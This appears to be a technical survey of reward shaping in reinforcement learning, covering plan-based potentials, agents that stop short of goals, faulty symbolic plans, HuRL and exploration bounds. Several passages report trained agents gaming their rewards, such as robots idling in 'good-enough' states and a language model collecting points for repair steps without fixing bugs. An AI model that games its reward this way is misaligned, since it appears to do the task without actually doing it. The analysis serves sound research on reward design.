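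| Move on which the agent enters the goal region | Go and stay there | Go, and the episode ends | Wait at 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 0.73 | 5.00 |
| 7 | 5.31 | 0.53 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 4.78 | 0.48 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 0.14 | 5.00 |

If the agent can stay in the goal region, waiting yields a higher return than going to the goal once the goal is eight or more moves away. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers only goals within seven moves. In seven moves, the tool in the pushing task travels at most 0.7 units on a table 3 units wide, so the guarantee covers very little of the task. Where the reward for waiting is smaller, the goal must be farther away before waiting yields more. Halfway along the plan, the reward is at most 0.25, and the goal must be at least 15 moves away.

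Even without waiting, an agent may prefer a slow route that follows the plan. Suppose an 11-state plan enters the goal region on the tenth move, while an unrewarded shortcut enters it on the seventh. Following the plan one state at a time is worth 5.35 and taking the shortcut is worth 5.31, so the best policy follows the plan. This is consistent with the guarantee because both routes have the same destination.

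The problem is much worse if the episode ends at the goal with a single reward of 1. Even one move from the goal, waiting is then worth 5 and finishing only 1. Once the agent is more than a fifth of the way along the plan, waiting exactly on the plan is better than finishing, because the reward there exceeds 0.1 per step. The best policy would follow the plan almost to the end and stop just outside the goal region.

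Raising the discount factor helps if the agent can stay in the goal region but hurts if the episode ends there. In the first case, raising γ to 0.99 extends the worst-case guarantee from 7 moves to 69. In the second, it raises the value of waiting from 5 to 50, while the reward for finishing is still at most 1. A designer can remove this incentive to wait by replacing the final reward of 1 with 1/(1 − γ), the value of staying in the goal region forever. Schubert and colleagues gave their training episodes random lengths, so agents could stay at the goal and keep collecting 1 per step. Someone who copied their plan reward into a task that ends on success would lose this protection against waiting.

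### Rewards that rise at every step

An agent that follows the plan gets larger and larger rewards on the way to the goal, whereas the worst-case calculation assumes it gets none. If each step forward gives at least as much reward as waiting, and the agent eventually reaches the goal region and can stay there, advancing is better than waiting for every γ between 0 and 1, however far away the goal is.

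Schubert and colleagues use this idea to prove a less demanding condition. They consider rewards outside the goal region that are powers of Δ, such as ½, ¼ and ⅛. The *step width* w is the number of time steps the agent may need to reach the next higher level. From then on, it must be able to stay at that level or above. The condition on the discount factor becomes

γ > Δ^(1/(w − 1)).

This has the same form as the worst-case bound, but uses the distance to the next level instead of the distance to the goal. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the agent can be hundreds of moves from the goal as long as each level is at most seven moves from the next. When w is 1, any positive γ is enough.

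This is a more plausible explanation of the pushing results than the worst-case bound, since the reward rises with every plan state. But it is only approximate, because the pushing rewards aren't powers of a single number and the robot can't follow the plan exactly. If the robot has to leave the plan to get around the box, its reward may fall before it rises again.

### Gaps in the proofs

This temporary fall in reward is a problem for the step-by-step proof. The definition of step width compares later rewards with the first reward the agent gets while climbing, which may be lower than the reward it could get by waiting. For example, suppose an agent can wait at a reward of 0.5. The only route to the goal region starts with a reward of 1/256, which doubles on each move, so the agent enters on the ninth move. The reward rises at every step of this route, so w is 1 and any positive γ should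 be enough. But with γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 5, more than the 4.84 from taking the route. To fix the proof, the definition would have to compare climbing with the best reward available from waiting.

The definition also can't hold literally on the last move. An agent that enters the goal region gets a reward of 1, and the definition would require its later rewards to be larger, but 1 is the maximum. Schubert and colleagues presumably meant to exempt this move.

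The proof of the worst-case bound has a similar problem. It assumes the agent gets no negative rewards on the way to the goal, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on rewards. Suppose the first move towards the goal gives a reward of −20 and the second enters the goal region. According to the bound, any γ above 0.5 is enough. But with γ = 0.9, going to the goal has a value of −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11, while waiting can have a value of 5. A larger γ would fix this example, so the theorem can still be true even though this bound is wrong.

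A more serious gap appears when the goal region B has two separate parts. The proof rules out policies that never enter B, but the definition requires the agent to end up in G, the part where the best policy for the task would go. Suppose an agent can enter one part on its fifth move or the other on its sixth. The task reward favors the nearer part, so that part is G. Suppose also that a seven-state plan leads to the farther part, and that the route to the nearer part is too far from the plan to earn any noticeable reward for following it. With γ = 0.9, the return under the plan reward is 7.01 for the farther part and 6.56 for the nearer one, so the agent prefers the part outside G.

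No discount factor corrects this, because for every γ between 0 and 1 the agent loses γ⁴ by arriving one move later but gains more than γ⁴ in plan rewards along the way. So the theorem is false as stated. This may not matter if either part of the goal region is acceptable, for example if a parcel can go to either of two doors. If the agent must reach the part that is optimal in the original task, the designer needs a stronger guarantee.

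### Limiting what an agent can earn by waiting

Robots have stopped short of the goal in practice. In *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model estimates a robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. With this estimate as the potential in the potential-based formula, robots succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on average across three real-world tasks. Without policy-invariant shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and Tan and colleagues report that the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there.

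They explain this with a simpler reward, the change in progress Φ(s') − Φ(s). Leaving out γ amounts to adding a small direct reward for staying in states with high progress. The agent isn't penalized for waiting, but it can lose progress if it tries to finish.

Suppose a robot is at progress 0.9 and one last attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. If it fails, progress drops to 0 and the robot can't try again. With a success reward of 1 and directly rewarding changes in progress, trying is worth 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.10, so waiting, which is worth 0, is better. With the potential-based formula and zero potential at the end, waiting forever is worth −0.9 and trying is worth −0.5, so trying is better. Potential-based shaping removes the advantage of staying in a safe position because the robot gradually loses the reward it received for progress, even if it does nothing.

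These results seem to conflict with the pushing experiments, in which direct rewards did much better, but the methods differ in several ways. Tan and colleagues rewarded agents when they completed the task and used a potential learned from video and human demonstrations. Schubert and colleagues rewarded agents for as long as they stayed at the goal and used a hand-made plan. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

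Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, found a milder form of the problem when training a language model on long computer tasks. After each turn, a program scored the model's progress from 0 to 1. When each turn's reward was the score itself rather than the change in the score, more attempts ran out of context (the limited amount of text the model can process) before the model submitted its work. Both models averaged 0.29 on 18 test tasks. In five attempts per task, the model trained on the score itself fully solved one task and the other solved two. The difference is small, and the score-based training also gave each turn no credit for later progress, so this isn't a clean test of waiting.

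A common way to discourage waiting is to give each reward only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), agents receive extra rewards within 200 metres of the goal, but only once per location and only if they are getting closer to the goal. This stops them from collecting rewards around the goal instead of going to it, although a longer route can still earn slightly more.

*DenseReward* (2026) instead divides each step's shaping reward by the length of the episode, to keep the total comparable to the reward for success. For example, if the reward is at most 0.5 per step before scaling, an agent that waits through a 300-step episode earns at most 0.5 in total. But each step then earns less than 0.002, which may be too little to guide the agent.

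Hu and colleagues limit the total reward for progress without making the reward for each advance so small. In their preferred method, each turn earns 0.25 times the change in progress, without discounting. These rewards add up to 0.25 times the final progress, however long the attempt takes. Success adds 1, so every successful attempt gets 1.25 and every failed attempt gets at most 0.25.

This ranks individual attempts correctly, but the average reward can still favour a less successful policy. Suppose one policy succeeds 40% of the time and almost finishes when it fails, while another succeeds 50% of the time and makes no progress when it fails. Their average rewards are about 0.65 and 0.625, so training would favour the first policy. Hu and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. A smaller multiplier lowers this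 limit but weakens the reward for partial progress.

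## What does the agent learn when the plan is wrong?

Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the optimal policy, even when the plan behind the reward is wrong. But in experiments with faulty symbolic plans, agents often failed to find that policy. Whether they succeeded depended on the type of error, the learning algorithm and how the designer turned plan steps into potentials.

### How plans go wrong

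*Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) groups plan errors into three types. First, a plan can leave out a necessary step or include a useless or impossible one. Second, a step can be ambiguous, so that the agent can complete it in a way that doesn't help. Third, the steps can be right but in an order that the agent can't carry out.

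*Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that has to get through a locked door. The person describing the task knows that the robot needs a key, but not that the house has several keys and only one fits, or that the robot has to recharge before it opens the door. The person also wrongly expects the door to stay open. A robot that follows the description exactly picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. Even with the right key, it can never reach the state that the description predicts, where the robot is in the room and the door is still open.

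The description is still useful because the robot does need a key before it can open the door. Most of the faulty plans researchers have tested are also partly right.

### Six flags and a correct plan

Grześ and Kudenko tested plan errors in their flag maze, where the agent collects up to six flags and takes them to an exit. They compared learning without shaping to shaping with four different potentials: the plan step, the values of all the abstract states, the number of flags collected, and the sum of the plan step and the number of flags. They ran each experiment for 100,000 episodes and usually repeated it ten times.

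The maze has an easy but poor solution. Reaching the exit ends the episode, and the reward is proportional to the number of flags the agent brings. Flag D is in the same room as the exit, so the agent soon finds a short route that collects only that flag. With γ = 0.99, collecting all six flags gives a higher return if it takes fewer than about 178 extra moves, but the agent can only learn this by exploring.

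In all ten runs, SARSA without shaping learned to collect only flag D and then leave. With a correct plan, SARSA learned to collect all six flags in some runs, but only with the plan-step potential or the combined potential. The plan therefore enabled SARSA to solve the task, but not reliably.

The second learner, DynaQ, collected many more flags in the same maze. Like SARSA, it stores Q-values in a table, but it also records what followed each action it has tried. After every real move, it replays some of these recorded moves and updates the table as if they had just happened again. Without shaping, it collected 5.4 flags on average. With either the plan-step potential or the combined one, it collected all six in all ten runs.

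### Four errors in the same maze

The first error made the plan too long. Grześ and Kudenko added a door between rooms E and B but left it out of the information given to the planner, so the plan still went the long way round through room C and hall B. This did not harm any of the learners' performance. The potential still rewarded the shortcut. An agent that tried the new door jumped from plan step 6 to step 9 and received a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, compared with 0.93 for the next step of the plan.

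In the second test, the planner assumed that this door existed when it didn't. The agent had to detour through room C and hall B, and it received no shaping reward until it reached room B. Grześ and Kudenko call this error "destructive for SARSA". But DynaQ found a solution close to the best one, and it did better with the faulty plan than with no shaping or with the flag count.

In the third test, the plan left out flag B. Only DynaQ with the plan-step potential did better than the plan. The rule that matches states to plan steps makes this error hard to overcome. Each plan state lists exactly which flags the agent has taken, and none of these lists includes flag B, so once the agent picks up flag B, its state can't match the plan again in that episode. The agent doesn't lose potential by taking the flag, but it has to find the rest of the route without the plan's help.

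The fourth plan listed every flag but in a poor order, so following it made the agent walk farther than necessary. Only DynaQ with the combined potential beat this plan.

Grześ and Kudenko show a graph only for the first error and summarise the other three in the text, so it isn't clear how large the differences were.

### Why DynaQ recovered more often

To improve on a faulty plan, the agent has to find a better route by chance and then learn that the route's early moves are worthwhile. With SARSA, value from a reward spreads back along a long route so slowly that the agent may settle on the short route to the exit first. DynaQ can also spread this value through simulated updates, so in a maze without randomness the agent only has to make each real move once.

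DynaQ also depended much less on the plan, since it collected most of the flags without one. Its success with a missing flag is therefore weak evidence that shaping works with bad plans. The result with the impossible door is stronger evidence, because DynaQ did better there with the faulty plan than without it.

SARSA and DynaQ received the same shaping rewards in that test, but only SARSA got stuck, which suggests that it had too little training. However, Grześ later showed that the potential should be zero at the exit, and the published rule does not set it to zero there, so an agent could finish with up to 16 units of leftover potential. Each flag is worth 100 in later versions of this task, so 16 units would not justify leaving a flag behind unless the detour to fetch it was barely worthwhile anyway.

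### Letting the agent correct the plan

In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) removed this complication by setting the potential of every end state to zero. They used the same maze and SARSA, but gave the planner one, two or three flags that didn't exist. In experiments repeated ten times, the agents still performed below the best level throughout 50,000 episodes, and their behaviour hardly changed after the first 5,000.

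A single non-existent flag can put most of a plan's steps out of the agent's reach. In an example from the paper, the only real flag is in room A, but the plan first sends the agent to take a flag in room C. The plan has steps 0 to 9, and every step from 3 onwards requires the flag from room C. The agent can never get past step 2, so the potential never guides it towards the real flag.

Efthymiadis and colleagues let the agent test the planner's facts and delete the false ones:

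1. After each episode, the agent updates a confidence value for every flag in the plan, based on how often it has found that flag.
2. If the value is below 0.3, the agent marks the flag for checking. The checks start only after a few hundred episodes, so that the agent has had time to learn something about the maze.
3. The next time the agent enters the room where the flag should be, it stops updating its Q-values and searches the room.
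4. If it finds the flag, it resets the confidence value and goes back to learning. If it doesn't, it deletes the flag from the planner's description, and the planner computes a new plan.

(The paper defines confidence as successes divided by failures. Its example gives a value of 1 after one success and no failures, though, which fits the share of episodes better.)

The search keeps the agent from deleting true facts from the plan. An agent that is still learning may miss a real flag many times, and without a search it would delete that flag.

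During the search, the agent tries every action once in every cell it reaches. When it has tried all the actions in a cell, or has walked out of the room, the simulator puts it back in the latest cell that has an untried action. An ordinary depth-first search would walk back, but Efthymiadis and colleagues don't assume that every move can be reversed. They count each jump as a time step to keep the comparison fair. A physical robot can't jump, but they suggest that it could search with its sensors. If actions had random results, the agent would also have to try each one several times before concluding that the flag wasn't there.

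With these revisions, agents took a few hundred episodes to perform as well as agents with a correct plan. The results were similar with up to eight false flags. Agents with a correct plan from the start still needed fewer steps over the whole experiment.

The method also works for flags that the planner doesn't know about. In *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013), when the agent picked up an unexpected flag, it added the flag to the description and replanned. Within a few hundred episodes, these agents also performed nearly as well as agents with a correct plan, while agents that couldn't revise the plan did not. In the 2008 experiments, SARSA had never overcome a missing flag.

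But flags are an easy case because the agent can check each one separately, and deleting one doesn't make any other fact false. Efthymiadis and colleagues left it to later research to study plans whose steps are in the wrong order or only sometimes work.

Revising a plan during training also changes the potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns against confusing progress through a plan with a change to the plan itself. If a new plan moves the agent's current state from step 2 to step 5, the agent hasn't achieved anything. Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials deals with this.

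### Why the later steps of a long plan stop helping

Some of the trouble comes from the potential function. When the potential is proportional to the plan step, each new step raises it by the same amount. But each move without progress incurs a penalty of 1 − γ times the agent's current potential, so the penalty grows as the agent advances.

Müller and colleagues calculate how long the agent can explore after reaching a new step before its gain is gone. Suppose the new step raises the potential from Φ to Φ′, and the agent then makes n moves without reaching another step. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

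[γΦ′ − Φ] + γ(γ − 1)Φ′ + γ²(γ − 1)Φ′ + … + γⁿ(γ − 1)Φ′.

Most of the terms cancel, as they do in the proof of policy invariance, and leave

γⁿ⁺¹Φ′ − Φ.

The total reaches zero when γⁿ⁺¹ = Φ/Φ′, which gives

n = ln(Φ′/Φ)/ln(1/γ) − 1.

So n depends only on γ and on the ratio between the two potentials. With a linear potential, this ratio is 2 when the agent goes from step 1 to step 2, but only 1.1 when it goes from step 10 to step 11.

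Müller and colleagues keep the ratio constant by making the potential grow exponentially. For step k of a plan with L steps, they use

Φ = R × bᵏ/bᴸ,

where R is the reward for reaching the goal and b is a constant base. End states still have a potential of zero. Each new step now multiplies the potential by b. The table shows n for γ = 0.99 and the base they chose, 32.

| Plan step just reached | Moves before the gain is gone, linear | Moves before the gain is gone, exponential |
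|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 344 |
| 5 | 21 | 344 |
| 11 | 8 | 344 |
| 20 | 4 | 344 |

If the next step is a room away, eight moves may not be enough to get there. A learner that has never reached the next step gets a small gain followed by a larger loss, so it may start to avoid step 11 even though the best policy hasn't changed.

The base has to be larger than 1/γ, or about 1.0101 here, because otherwise the agent loses reward on the move that completes a plan step. Müller and colleagues confirmed this in a household task. Agents never solved the task within 500,000 steps with a base of 1.01, but their success rates quickly reached 0.8 to 1.0 with all the larger bases tried.

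A large base makes the early rewards tiny, though. In a 12-step plan with base 32, the potential at step 2 is less than a trillionth of the goal reward. A learner with a table can still use a potential this small, because it picks the highest entry however small the difference. A neural network's errors would probably be larger than that difference. With base 2, the potential at step 2 would be about a thousandth of the goal reward, and the agent would have 68 moves to explore at every step.

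### Learning several ways to complete a step

Exponential potentials don't tell the agent which key to pick up. Guan and colleagues address ambiguous steps directly with a method called ASGRL, which uses the symbolic description to divide the task into parts instead of shaping the task reward:

1. It finds the *landmarks*, facts that have to become true in every plan that is valid under the description, and the order in which they have to become true.
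2. For each landmark, it trains several policies, called skills. A skill gets a reward of 1 for making the landmark true, minus a penalty if other skills tend to end in the same state.
3. A higher-level learner chooses one skill for each landmark. It receives a reward only when the whole sequence reaches the goal.

The penalty helps when the description leaves something out. The easiest skill for reaching the landmark "the door is open" goes straight to the door and leaves the robot with an empty battery. If a second skill ends in the same state equally often, each gets a penalty proportional to ln 2, or about 0.69. The skills avoid the penalty by ending in different states, so one may learn to recharge first. The higher-level learner can then discover that only this skill leads to the goal, although the description never mentions a battery. Guan and colleagues keep the penalty below 1, so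 making the landmark true always earns a positive reward.

ASGRL can tolerate many errors, but it requires at least one way to reach the goal in which the facts become true in the order given by some valid plan.

Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL on a household task, a crafting task and a platform game, with ten runs of each method. ASGRL solved all three with high success rates. The alternatives failed, including ordinary Q-learning and shaping with a potential that counted the landmarks reached. This seemed to show that plan-based shaping doesn't work with a faulty plan.

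### Four tests of faulty plans

Müller and colleagues disputed this conclusion. They compared ASGRL with Q-learning that used no plan and with Q-learning shaped by a linear or exponential potential. They ran each method ten times, for up to 500,000 steps per run. They kept the potential no larger than the goal reward and set it to zero whenever an episode ended.

The platform game, Mario, comes from Guan and colleagues. The agent has to fetch two keys from the level below and come back up to open a door. A ladder breaks after one use and a tube only leads down, so the agent has to go down the tube and up the ladder. The plan leaves out the tube and one of the keys, and sends the agent down and back up the ladder.

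In the household task, the robot has to open two locked doors with different keys and recharge before it reaches the goal. In the plan, any key opens either door. A second, "over-planned" version adds ten useless steps that lead the robot around the first room to a key that opens nothing.

The fourth test is a crafting game based on Minecraft. The agent has to make a series of tools, ending with shears to harvest grass, and it dies if it enters a lake of lava. The agent can carry only one of each item, but the person who wrote the plan didn't know this, so the plan begins with collecting four pieces of wood, then making three planks, then two sticks.

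| Task | No plan | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Learned well | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household | 40% of runs reliable | More reliable than no plan | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster |
| Over-planned household | Same task as above | Slightly slower than before | Never succeeded | Highest success rate |
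| Minecraft | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One run, unreliably | All ten runs reliable after 150,000 steps |

ASGRL's one requirement is that some successful attempt follows the order in the plan. It failed in Minecraft because the agent can't hold four pieces of wood, so no successful attempt can follow that order. The shaped agents could skip steps because their potential depends on the highest plan step reached so far. With the exponential potential, they skipped the impossible repetitions and learned to make the missing items later, when the plan required them.

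The over-planned household is the clearest example of a training shortfall. Agents trained with the linear potential never reached the goal in any test, while those trained with the exponential potential had the highest success rate. Both groups used the same plan and learning algorithm, and neither potential changes the best policy. The plan began with ten extra steps, so all the useful steps came late, where a linear potential leaves the agent only a few moves to explore.

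Some of the disagreement with Guan and colleagues is unrelated to plans. Q-learning without a plan failed at Mario in their experiments but learned it well in those of Müller and colleagues, who attribute the difference to exploration. Müller and colleagues reduced the rate of random actions only after the agent reached the goal, as ASGRL does, rather than after every episode. They also stored successful attempts and trained on them repeatedly, which has much the same effect as DynaQ's simulated updates. Either change could have helped the shaped agents recover from bad plans.

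These experiments also don't show whether the agents stopped following the bad advice. Müller and colleagues measured how often agents reached the goal but didn't report the routes they took. The best policy skips the useless loop in the first room, but an agent that walked the loop and then reached the goal would still count as a success. According to Müller and colleagues, ASGRL can't learn to ignore such steps because it tries to reach as many landmarks as possible before the goal.

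### Faulty plans and neural networks

The experiments with flags, keys and crafting mostly used tables rather than neural networks. Researchers have since trained neural networks with plan-based rewards, but few have knowingly given them a wrong plan. The closest example is Luo and Cai's maze with blocked doors, where a bonus for following a single path became useless once the path was blocked, although that bonus wasn't potential-based.

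In *Learning from Less*, Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025) trained networks with PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, in grids where the agent can reach the goal through an open blue door or fetch a red key and unlock a red door. The agent gets a bonus for completing each step of a planner's plan in the right order, and the bonus shrinks as the episode goes on. In a 16×16 grid, PPO learned the task with these bonuses and failed without them, in three runs of each. But a language model wrote the planner's rules and people corrected them before training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a mistake remains.

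A mistake in the plan could do more damage with these bonuses than with a potential. Suppose the planner wrongly believes that the blue door is locked. If the bonuses for fetching the red key and opening the red door are worth 0.5 each, and the goal is worth 1, the agent earns about 2 by the red route and about 1 by the blue route. The bonuses would change the objective, so the best policy would take the detour however long training lasted. If the plan contained an impossible step, the bonuses would stop there, because Ye and colleagues give no reward for skipping ahead.

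Müller and Kudenko used incomplete exponential potentials with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the potential measured only the pole's angle, although the cart also has to stay on its track, and shaping still helped when they added a suitable constant to the potential. This is encouraging, but the angle is available at every moment and doesn't send the agent to the wrong place, as a bad plan can. Their largest potential was also only about 32 times the smallest before they added the constant, so the network never had to learn from the tiny rewards that a long plan would produce.

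A plan that would work for a perfect agent can also fail for the agent that has to carry it out. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a system for text games in which a manager component sets subgoals and an employee component tries to reach them. A perfect employee could follow a fixed list of subgoals taken from successful attempts, but a real one may collect the wrong items or too many, and then the rest of the list no longer fits its situation. When the manager could adapt its subgoals, it gradually found easier ones that suited the employee, and success rates rose.

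Plans that stop before the goal may not help at all. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that shaping rewards with such plans was ineffective.

The ambiguous key has a close parallel in the training of language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to fix software bugs. The model learned from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so it learned nothing when every attempt failed. The trainers added points for steps that a repair normally involves, such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. These points created differences to learn from and kept the training going. But a model can take these steps without fixing anything, just as a robot can pick up a key that doesn't fit. The points rewarded activity but didn't get the model past where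 it had been stuck. They weren't potential-based, and the bugs may have been too hard for this model under any reward.

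## How can training reduce its reliance on the plan?

A designer who can't correct a faulty plan can still make it count for less as training goes on. The simplest way is to multiply the shaping reward by a weight that shrinks. *AtomicRL* (2026) does this for robots that learn long manipulation tasks. The potential combines the number of the robot's current step with its estimated progress within that step. The weight is constant at first, then falls linearly between two chosen points in training to a chosen fraction of its starting value. If that fraction is zero, only the task reward remains after the decline.

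With the exact potential-based formula, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged at every weight, so fading the weight isn't needed to protect the objective. Fading helps when an implementation departs from the formula. For example, *AtomicRL* computes shaping rewards only for non-terminal updates, so a robot can end an episode with some potential left over. Reducing the weight to zero removes this error. But fading also changes the values the critic has to learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

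The weight can also depend on how well the agent is doing. *LaGEA* (2025) gives a robot extra rewards from a vision-language model only when the robot fails, and lowers their weight as it succeeds more often and gets closer to its goals. This keeps the guidance in place until the agent improves, whereas a fixed schedule removes it at a set time even if the agent has learned nothing. However, bad guidance that prevents all progress might then never fade.

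*Planner-R1* (2025) trains language models to write plans, using a reward that becomes sparser in stages. The model first earns partial credit for each constraint its plan satisfies, then credit for satisfying whole categories of constraints, and finally a reward only if the entire plan passes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) includes a similar dense-to-sparse curriculum among the rewards it compares.

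### Replacing the distant future with a guess

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the discount factor as well as the reward. Their method, HuRL, starts with a guess h(s) of the best return available from each state, which could come from a planner. (Unlike the h in A*, a higher number here is better.) The learner then trains with

reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s') and discount factor λγ.

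HuRL reduces the agent's reliance on the guess by raising a mixing coefficient, λ, during training. This coefficient lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the PPO setting of the same name. At λ = 0, the agent looks one move ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. At λ = 1, it ignores the guess and trains on the original task. The agent looks roughly 1/(1 − λγ) moves ahead. With γ = 0.99, that is 2 moves at λ = 0.5, 17 at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 1.

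The reshaped task is equivalent to potential-based shaping with h as the potential and a smaller discount factor in the learner. Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary shaping falls short because it leaves the discount factor unchanged. Even with a perfect potential, a learner with the original discount factor still has to estimate long-term consequences that the potential already contains.

If the guess is perfect, the best policy is the same at every λ. If it is wrong, a small λ can mislead the agent. Suppose a robot stands at a junction, with γ = 0.9. Reaching the exit, five moves to the west, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. To the east, a corridor stops at a wall after two cells, but the map wrongly shows an exit there, three moves from the junction. The guesses are correct in the western corridor, but in the two cells of the eastern one they are 0.9 and 1. The table gives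 the robot's return in the reshaped task.

| λ | Go west to the exit | Go east and wait at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0 |

Until λ reaches about 0.77, the best policy is to go east and wait at the wall forever. The designer accepts this change in the objective for a while because it makes the problem easier.

### Splitting the error in two

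Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall on the original task is the sum of a *regret* and a *bias*. Write V for values in the original task, W for values in the reshaped task, an asterisk for the best policy and π for the agent's policy. From a starting state s₀, the two terms are

regret = λ[W*(s₀) − Wπ(s₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [W*(s) − Wπ(s)],

bias = [V*(s₀) − W*(s₀)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [h(s') − W*(s')].

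The averages cover the states the agent visits and give earlier states more weight. Regret measures how badly the agent has learned the reshaped task, and bias measures the harm done by solving that task instead of the original one.

At λ = 0.5, a robot that waits at the eastern wall solves the reshaped task perfectly, so its regret is zero. Its bias is −0.117 + 0.773 = 0.656, the whole value of the exit. At λ = 1, the bias is zero, but a robot that never finds the exit has a regret of 0.656. Raising λ therefore reduces bias but can increase regret, so it helps only if the agent has learned enough by then to keep the regret small.

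Adding a constant to every guess changes neither term. If the guesses are within ε of the true values after such a shift, the bias is at most

[(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]² × ε.

With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 2,550ε at λ = 0.5, so a very short horizon requires a very accurate guess.

Guesses that are too high cause more trouble than guesses that are too low. Cheng and colleagues call a guess *improvable* if every state has an action whose immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least as high as the current guess. They show that this removes the part of the bias that comes from overestimates in the states the agent visits. The cell at the eastern wall doesn't meet this condition, because its guess is 1 and the robot's best action there is to stay, which gives only 0.9 × 1. A map that leaves out a wall produces overestimates like this. A roadmap with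 unnecessarily long routes makes the guesses too low, which is safer here as long as the robot can drive those routes.

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues used SAC, an actor-critic algorithm, and ran each method 30 times. In a sparse-reward task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, the guess was based mostly on the distance between the arm's tip and the target. SAC struggled both without guidance and with potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. However, HuRL had two extra schedule settings, which the researchers tuned for each task.

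These results provide little evidence about recovering from a bad plan. In the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the best schedule found by tuning kept λ near 0.95, so the guidance was never fully removed. Performance fell when λ was above 0.98. The researchers also tested a deliberately poor guess in a chain of ten states. It misled the agent at λ = 0.5, but the best policy became correct again as λ approached 1. They warn that a bad guess can still slow learning, and leave it to future work to adjust λ to the quality of the guess.

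### What remains after the guidance is gone

Restoring the original objective doesn't immediately change what the agent does. Suppose the robot at the junction uses tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. After training at λ = 0.5, its estimate for waiting at the wall is 0.82. If the designer then sets λ to 1, that estimate falls by 1% each time the robot waits.

If the robot has already learned that going back to the western exit is worth 0.53, it leaves the wall after 43 more updates. But if it has only ever moved east, its estimates for all other moves are still zero. The estimate for waiting then shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so a robot that always takes the highest-rated action never leaves. It needs random moves to find an exit, which is now seven moves away instead of five. Removing the guidance restores the original objective, but the robot needs more training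 to learn how to achieve it.

HuRL stores the agent's raw experience and calculates the rewards with the current λ, so old bonuses don't stay in the data. But recalculating rewards doesn't help the agent find an exit it has never reached, so the designer has to fade the guidance while the agent is still exploring, or restart exploration afterwards. PPO has the same problem if its policy has become almost certain to go east.

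### Using the plan as an upper limit

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) uses the guess to decide where the agent can stop exploring. The method starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts the outcomes of each action, builds a model from the counts and plans with it. UCBVI adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, so the agent keeps testing them until there is good evidence that they are poor.

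The guess, G(s), has to satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βG(s)

in every state, for some number β of at least 1. In other words, it may be too low, but by no more than a factor of β. The modified algorithm uses it in two ways. It makes the exploration bonus roughly proportional to G/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. It also cuts any estimated value above βG(s) down to βG(s).

Suppose the best return from a junction is 80, but one corridor leads to a state worth only 40. If G is exact and β is 1.5, the agent can't value that state at more than 60. After trying the entrance enough times, it stops going in, so it never has to explore states reachable only through that entrance. If β is 2.5, the limit is 100, which is more than the 80 available elsewhere, so it doesn't rule the corridor out. Ruling out small mistakes requires a much better guess. If a wrong step reduces the best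 return from 80 to 78, β has to be below about 1.026 to rule that step out directly.

Gupta and colleagues prove a limit on the total reward the agent loses over T episodes. Leaving out logarithms and a term that grows slowly with T, it is proportional to

HβGₘₐₓ√(SAT),

where H is the length of an episode, Gₘₐₓ the highest guess, S the number of states that remain after pruning and A the number of actions. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode. For a given average loss, the number of episodes is therefore proportional to S(βGₘₐₓ)². Halving the number of states halves the episodes, and halving βGₘₐₓ reduces them to a quarter. These are worst-case limits, so actual savings may differ.

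In experiments in small mazes, the guesses were the true values multiplied by random factors. The full method learned most efficiently, usually followed by a version that only limited the values. The gain was larger when the agent started between two corridors and could ignore the one without the goal than in a single corridor, where there was little to ignore. Changing β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values of β slowed learning. A version that learned β during training did about as well as one that was given it, except when β was large.

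This method and HuRL are vulnerable to opposite errors in the plan. The false exit in the eastern corridor satisfies the condition because the guess there is too high. The agent goes there, counts the outcomes, and leaves once the exploration bonus has shrunk. The dangerous error is a map that shows a wall across the only real opening. If the guess beyond that opening is zero, no β satisfies the condition, and the upper limit on the values can keep the agent away from the goal permanently because, unlike the bonus, it does not fade with experience.

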